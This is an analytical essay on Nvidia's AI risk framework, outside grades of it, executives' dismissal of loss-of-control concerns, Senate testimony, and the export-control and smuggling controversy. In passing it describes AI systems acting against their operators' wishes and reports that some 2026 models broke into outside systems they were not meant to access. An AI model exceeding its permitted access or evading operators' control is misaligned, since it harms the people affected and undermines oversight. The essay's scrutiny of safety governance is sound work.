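The one worked example is a model that produces disinformation when prompted to. The hazard starts with a score of 49. Blocking toxic prompts makes it less likely, limiting the rate of requests slows its onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect. Together, these measures reduce the score to 5.

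No combination of values in Nvidia's table gives 49. The closest score is 48 (4 × 4 × 3, for instance), and the next one up is 64. The example is only a template, so the error does no direct harm, but it suggests that nobody checked the arithmetic.

The size of the drop is a bigger problem. Those three safeguards can lower the score from 48 to 5 only if frequency falls from 4 to 1, which means blocking toxic prompts would have to turn a high-probability hazard into a very-low-probability one. In Young's 2025 test, one of Nvidia's safety classifiers caught less than half of the harmful prompts.

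As with NeMo Guardrails, people who download the model can leave out all three safeguards, and Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk in that case. A more useful example would have given two residual scores, one for Nvidia's servers and one for everybody else's, which might be close to the original 49.

### The four frontier hazards

For frontier models, Simkin and colleagues list four hazards:

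- **Cyber offense:** finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.
- **Weapons of mass destruction:** helping people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** disinformation and influence campaigns.
- **Discrimination at scale:** bias and unlawful discrimination.

The list omits loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. It also omits the use of AI to speed up AI research, which several other companies track. It includes discrimination, which is unusual but fits Nvidia's trustworthy AI principles and Pope's earlier work on the justice system.

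Autonomy is one of the document's three MR ratings, and Simkin and colleagues suggest restricting a model's ability to set itself new goals, carry out long tasks, call other software or browse the web. That's good advice for limiting loss of control, though they don't call it that. But Nvidia built Nemotron 3 Ultra for long-running tasks by AI agents, a capability its own risk document suggests restricting.

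The plans for testing are thin too. Simkin and colleagues name public benchmarks, including WMDP, a set of questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They concede that few benchmarks measure frontier risks directly and that teams may have to repurpose others. They also list GLUE as a test of whether a model generates false or misleading content, but GLUE tests language understanding, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the model doesn't generate any content. They rely on human red teams to fill the gaps but don't say how many people, how much time or what expertise this would take.

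### What the Seoul commitments asked for

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised that their safety frameworks would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the companies chose them and give examples. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds.

Nvidia's document has no such threshold, and no score on its 64-point scale counts as too high. Simkin and colleagues mention "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but don't say when a pause would be necessary. They describe removing a model from the market or deleting it as a last resort, which would come too late for an open model because other people could already have copies.

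Nvidia does better on accountability. Companies promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Simkin and colleagues describe separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines and product launches, but they don't name the teams or give an example of one stopping a launch. The MR levels make clear what kind of approval each product needs.

Under the commitments, companies are also meant to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in assessing risk. Nvidia consulted stakeholders for its list of hazards and uses testing software from outside firms, but the document describes no role for outsiders in judging a model or checking that Nvidia follows its own rules.

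The promise to publish a framework had a deadline, and thresholds are meant to be set early because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to set them generously. Both points weigh against waiting, although a company without frontier models could argue that the commitments don't yet require it to set thresholds.

### How SaferAI and METR graded it

The most detailed outside assessment comes from SaferAI, an organization that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nvidia got 16%, tying with xAI for eighth place.

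| | Nvidia | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 14% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 11% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 14% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 23% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| **Overall** | **16%** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** |

Every company scored terribly, partly because the standard is deliberately aspirational. The individual criteria are more informative than Nvidia's two-point gap to the median, which means little when the scoring involves this much judgment.

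Nvidia scored 3% for setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that this would be easy to fix, because Nvidia already calculates residual risk and could name a score that no product may exceed. They would prefer a limit in concrete terms, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. They also object to the disinformation example because Nvidia doesn't explain why the score falls to 5 or why 5 is acceptable.

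Nvidia got 0% for internal audit, external audit and board oversight, because the document mentions none of them. Nvidia has since promised an outside auditor and a board committee in the White House accord that Huang signed in September 2026.

Nvidia did surprisingly well in other areas. It scored 75% for handling incidents and 75% for risk culture, both the highest of any company, and tied with OpenAI at 75% for tracking risks. Stelling and colleagues were impressed by its repository of potential hazards and by what they call a commitment to regular safety drills.

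That last reading is generous. Simkin and colleagues wrote that regular drills ensure that a company has tested its emergency plans, but they did not explicitly write that Nvidia holds drills. Much of the document similarly describes what good risk management involves and leaves readers to assume that Nvidia does it.

Stelling and colleagues also gave Nvidia 50% for describing how it would secure its models, citing measures such as "extreme isolation of weight storage". That phrase isn't in the March 2025 copy of Nvidia's document, or among the passages that they list as evidence for the score. It may come from another version, or it may be a mistake. Halving that mark would lower Nvidia's total by less than one point, so the overall picture wouldn't change. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which the study discloses.)

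METR made a simpler comparison, checking the same 12 companies' policies for nine common elements. Nvidia's policy has five: security for model weights, safeguards at deployment, conditions for halting development, accountability and a plan for updating the policy. It lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule for testing and a plan for ensuring that tests bring out everything a model can do. Only Cohere's policy has fewer elements.

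METR seems to have credited Nvidia on halting development because of the vague line about pausing "when necessary", which Stelling and colleagues scored at 25%. The missing conditions for halting deployment matter more because Nvidia releases so many open models.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a common objection to such studies, that they grade documents rather than practice. Nvidia's sustainability report, for example, describes dataset approvals and pre-release checks that earned no points because they aren't in the framework. The objection is weaker here than it was for Wang and colleagues' study, because the Seoul promise was to publish a framework with particular contents, and anyone can check whether Nvidia's has them.

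Simkin and colleagues argue for Nvidia that use, capability and autonomy are a better guide to risk than the computing power used in training, though they admit that their simplified categories have reliability problems. Their argument is reasonable, because a small model that designs toxins could be far more dangerous than a huge one that writes marketing copy, and a rule based only on computing power would miss the small one. But the Seoul commitments don't require thresholds based on computing power. They let companies use capabilities, estimates of risk or the way a model is deployed, and Nvidia already rates all of these.

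## What Nvidia's executives say about AI risk, and what the company lobbies for

Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment does not list loss of control as a hazard. This fits what the company's leaders have said publicly since 2023, roughly that AI will soon be as capable as people and that nobody needs to worry about losing control of it.

### Jensen Huang's forecasts

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and runs it today, has repeatedly predicted when AI will match people, and each answer depended on what he meant by that. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2023, he said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, meaning software that could take a wide range of tests and do about as well as an ordinary person. At Stanford in March 2024, he again predicted five years for passing tests, but said AGI could take much longer by other definitions,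 because scientists disagree about how the mind works and engineers need a defined target.

At a Financial Times event in November 2025, Huang said AI was already general enough to be very useful and treated the date of AGI's arrival as an academic question. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had arrived. Fridman had defined it as an AI that could start and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang pointed out that the company wouldn't have to last, and said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building another Nvidia.

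These forecasts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because one is about passing exams and the other is about briefly running a hit company. But the second definition should have raised a question about safety. An AI that runs a company has to spend money, sign contracts and deal with strangers, mostly without asking anyone first. If AI can already do that, it matters a great deal whether it does what its owner wants.

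Huang has mostly dismissed that worry. On Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, he argued that much of the extra computing power in newer models goes into checking their own work, so they become safer as they become more capable. On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with "doomer" stories from science fiction, and he questioned the motives of chief executives who ask governments for regulation. He has also said that separate AI laws in each state would bring the industry to a halt.

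Checking its work helps a model avoid honest mistakes, but it doesn't help if the model is pursuing the wrong goal, because the model will then pursue that goal more carefully too.

### The argument with Dario Amodei

Huang's best-known opponent is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who often warns about catastrophic risks and job losses. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. According to Huang, Amodei thought AI was so dangerous, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that developing AI safely means doing it in the open, where others can inspect the work.

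Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this, and that he wanted a national transparency standard for all developers, including Anthropic. On the Big Technology podcast that July, Amodei called Huang's version an outrageous lie. He also objected to being called a "doomer", saying he understood the harm slow progress can do because his father had died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later.

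Amodei is more convincing in this exchange, because asking for rules that bind your own company is very different from asking for a monopoly. Huang's argument for openness is better than his description of Amodei, since outsiders can study an open model in ways they can't study a closed one. But his argument leaves out that nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

The two companies also do business together. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Whatever one thinks of the comparison, he was criticizing a major investor and supplier, which isn't usually how people behave when they are only looking after their own interests. (Anthropic does benefit if its Chinese competitors can't get chips.)

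### Bill Dally's testimony

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made a fuller case against fears of losing control of AI when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September 2023, the day Nvidia endorsed the White House commitments. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) called uncontrollable AGI "science fiction, not reality". He argued that AI is a software program that can affect only what people connect its outputs to. In his example, a model might be able to explain how to fly a plane but has no way of taking one over. He concluded that people will always decide how much power to give AI and can keep a human in the loop for anything they like.

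Dally warned that frontier models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, and said developers shouldn't release them until they are safe. However, he defined frontier models as a future generation that would vastly exceed anything then available, and described the limits of existing models as well understood. Nvidia's risk assessment later used a similar definition of frontier models.

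Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wasn't reassured and told Dally, "Science fiction has a way of coming true," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Dally replied that he had meant AI that escapes control, not AI that works autonomously, which already existed in vehicles. He proposed putting a person between the model and any grievous harm.

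This advice was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023 but is harder to apply to agents, which people use largely to avoid approving every step. Dally was right that software can affect only what it's connected to, but the companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 hadn't meant to give the models that access.

Dally wanted the government to regulate AI according to how it is used. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a model that chooses a medical procedure needs strict rules, while one that controls a building's temperature doesn't. He wrote in his testimony that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", but when he spoke he said that they "could be", and only "when necessary".

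The other two witnesses wanted stronger rules. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, favored requiring a license to deploy the most advanced models, much as aviation regulators certify a new Boeing before an airline can fly it. He also wanted emergency brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits, ethical principles and similar steps "half measures". He wanted companies to be liable for harm and some uses banned outright. Dally had just told the senators that the genie was out of the bottle, but Hartzog urged them to resist the idea that AI is inevitable.

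Ossoff then raised the hardest case for Dally's approach, a model that helps an unsophisticated person make a weapon of mass destruction and is easy to move once trained. Dally agreed that even very large models would fit on a USB drive. He concluded that governments can regulate how people use and deploy models but will struggle to regulate their creation, because developers would go elsewhere.

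But someone who wants to make a weapon won't apply for a license to use the model. If models are that easy to copy, the best time to stop a dangerous one is before it is trained, and training a large model takes many chips. So Dally's point about USB drives is a fairly good argument for controlling chips, though an incomplete one, because, as Smith told Ossoff, a small specialized model might be dangerous without needing as many Nvidia GPUs.

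Dally also said that no country or company controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. American chips might be the most efficient and easiest to use, he said, but developers abroad had alternatives. His general outlook doesn't seem to have changed since. At the Financial Times event in November 2025, he said that asking when machines will match people was the wrong question, because the goal is to augment people, not replace them. That may well be Nvidia's goal, but Ossoff had asked about people with other goals.

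### Who makes Nvidia's case in Washington

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, wrote the company's public response when the dispute over export controls intensified in January 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia announced a new vice president for global intelligence, who reports to Huang and leads a team of former government staff that will deal with the intelligence and national security community.

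Nvidia disclosed about $640,000 of federal lobbying in 2024 and several times that in 2025. Even the higher figure is very small for a company of its size, and it understates Nvidia's influence because the company's most important lobbyist is Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that when Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026, President Trump phoned him twice and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Trump took credit when the board reinstated Huang. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said, according to Huamani and Madhani.

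### Export controls and the sales to China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets performance limits above which companies need a license to send chips to restricted countries, and it can refuse the license. When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker ones for China. BIS tightened the limits a year later to cover those too, and Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

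The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 let close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept China shut out. Finkle called it overreach and argued that it would push customers toward foreign suppliers without making America safer. Anthropic supported the rule with some changes, and cited smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect.

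Its policy on China then changed several times:

- **April 2025:** the administration required a license for the H20, which cost Nvidia a $4.5 billion write-down.
- **July and August 2025:** it agreed to allow H20 sales, and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue.
- **December 2025:** Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, if the government got 25%.
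- **January 2026:** BIS set conditions for those sales, including independent testing and a cap on volume.

Some members of Congress wanted tighter limits. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, arguing that it addressed a problem that didn't exist, and negotiators left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. The next month, a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The Commerce Department has since introduced rules on remote access, which matter because a Chinese developer can rent Nvidia chips in Singapore or Malaysia without importing any.

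Nvidia argues that every sale it loses goes to a Chinese rival such as Huawei, which spends the money on better chips. It also wants foreign developers to keep building on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because software written for CUDA is expensive to move to other chips. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said American companies should be able to compete abroad with older chips when the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable".

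Supporters of the controls see restricting access to computing power as a way to limit what other people can build. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and training an advanced model takes thousands of them, so governments can count and withhold chips in a way they can't with software. This reasoning applies to Chinese military AI, most senators' main worry, and to anyone else who might train a dangerous model.

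The disagreement is largely about how fast China can replace Nvidia's chips. If Chinese chips will soon be good enough, the controls delay China only briefly and deprive American companies of a large market. If they will stay several years behind, every H200 sold to China helps it substantially. Nvidia tends to argue that Chinese alternatives are strong enough to make controls pointless, and also that Chinese developers will depend on American technology if they can get it. Both could be true for a while, but that dependence matters less as the alternatives improve.

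### Smuggling and the new compliance program

Huang used to say confidently that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* compares those assurances with his closed-door interview with House investigators on 1 December 2026. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count, reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The count proves little, because the interview lasted more than 11 hours and nobody remembers everything. Two days later, he told the Senate that, regretfully, he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China.

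Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. He thought the chips were diverted further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold them to computer manufacturers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that the end users were "not my customers". In 2023, Dally had told senators that "we need to be very careful about who we sell our technology to", but vetting direct buyers does not by itself prevent later diversion.

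Congress was investigating partly because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department has a criminal investigation into possible export violations involving Megaspeed. American officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, though the attorney general said in November that his department hadn't reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang denied giving her confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

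He resigned amid the controversy on 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). The board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Prickett (2026), in *Nvidia clamps down on export rules*, links the committee to questions about the relationship and about export compliance. On 30 November, the day before the House interview, Nvidia announced a larger program:

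- Cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of chips.
- Nvidia will apply the Commerce Department's remote access rules worldwide, and it supports a law to put them on a firmer footing.
- A new chief compliance officer will report to Huang and the board. Nvidia was still looking for one.
- The chief security officer will report directly to Huang.
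- Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence is the most important part because it could show where a chip is long after Nvidia has sold it. So far, it covers only slightly more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about as many as xAI put in a single data center in 2024. Huang also told the Senate that some customers and countries might not accept it, and those are presumably the ones where Nvidia most needs it.

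The program covers where chips are and who can use them. Nvidia didn't promise to ask what buyers plan to train, so an approved customer could use its chips to build a very dangerous model without breaking any of these rules.

### Does commercial interest shape Nvidia's view of risk?

In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of spending years boosting profits by putting national security at risk with respect to China.

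The best evidence for such a charge would be internal documents showing that executives took a risk more seriously in private than in public. None have come out, though Congress has only started looking. The next best would be a pattern of public mistakes that all favor sales, and Nvidia's statements about smuggling show one. Huang was sure it wasn't happening, his company mocked Anthropic for describing it, and he admitted it only when Congress was investigating. Nvidia may have been honestly mistaken, but it had good reason not to look very hard for smuggling.

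Nvidia's position on supply has also shifted. A year before its November announcement, the company fought a bill that would have put American buyers first. In the announcement, it said it had "always supported first and best access" to chips for American and allied customers, and that Congress should help decide which chips can go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Nvidia may have favored the practice without wanting a law about it, but it changed its tone only when it badly needed support in Congress.

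The case is weaker for loss of control. Huang and Dally have held much the same view since 2023, and Dally gave reasons that anyone can examine, although predicting that AI will be hugely capable and harmless does help sell chips. Some of their arguments have support from people with no commercial interest. Hartzog, who wanted far stricter rules than Dally, agreed with Ossoff that governments couldn't track every model, and worried about the surveillance it would take to try. Rules for particular uses are also a sensible way to handle a biased hiring tool or a bad medical chatbot, which are the kinds of harm most people are likely to encounter first.

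As Dally says, people can always keep a human in the loop, but they often choose not to. Nvidia is in a good position to know how often, since it sells the chips, models and software that many AI agents run on.
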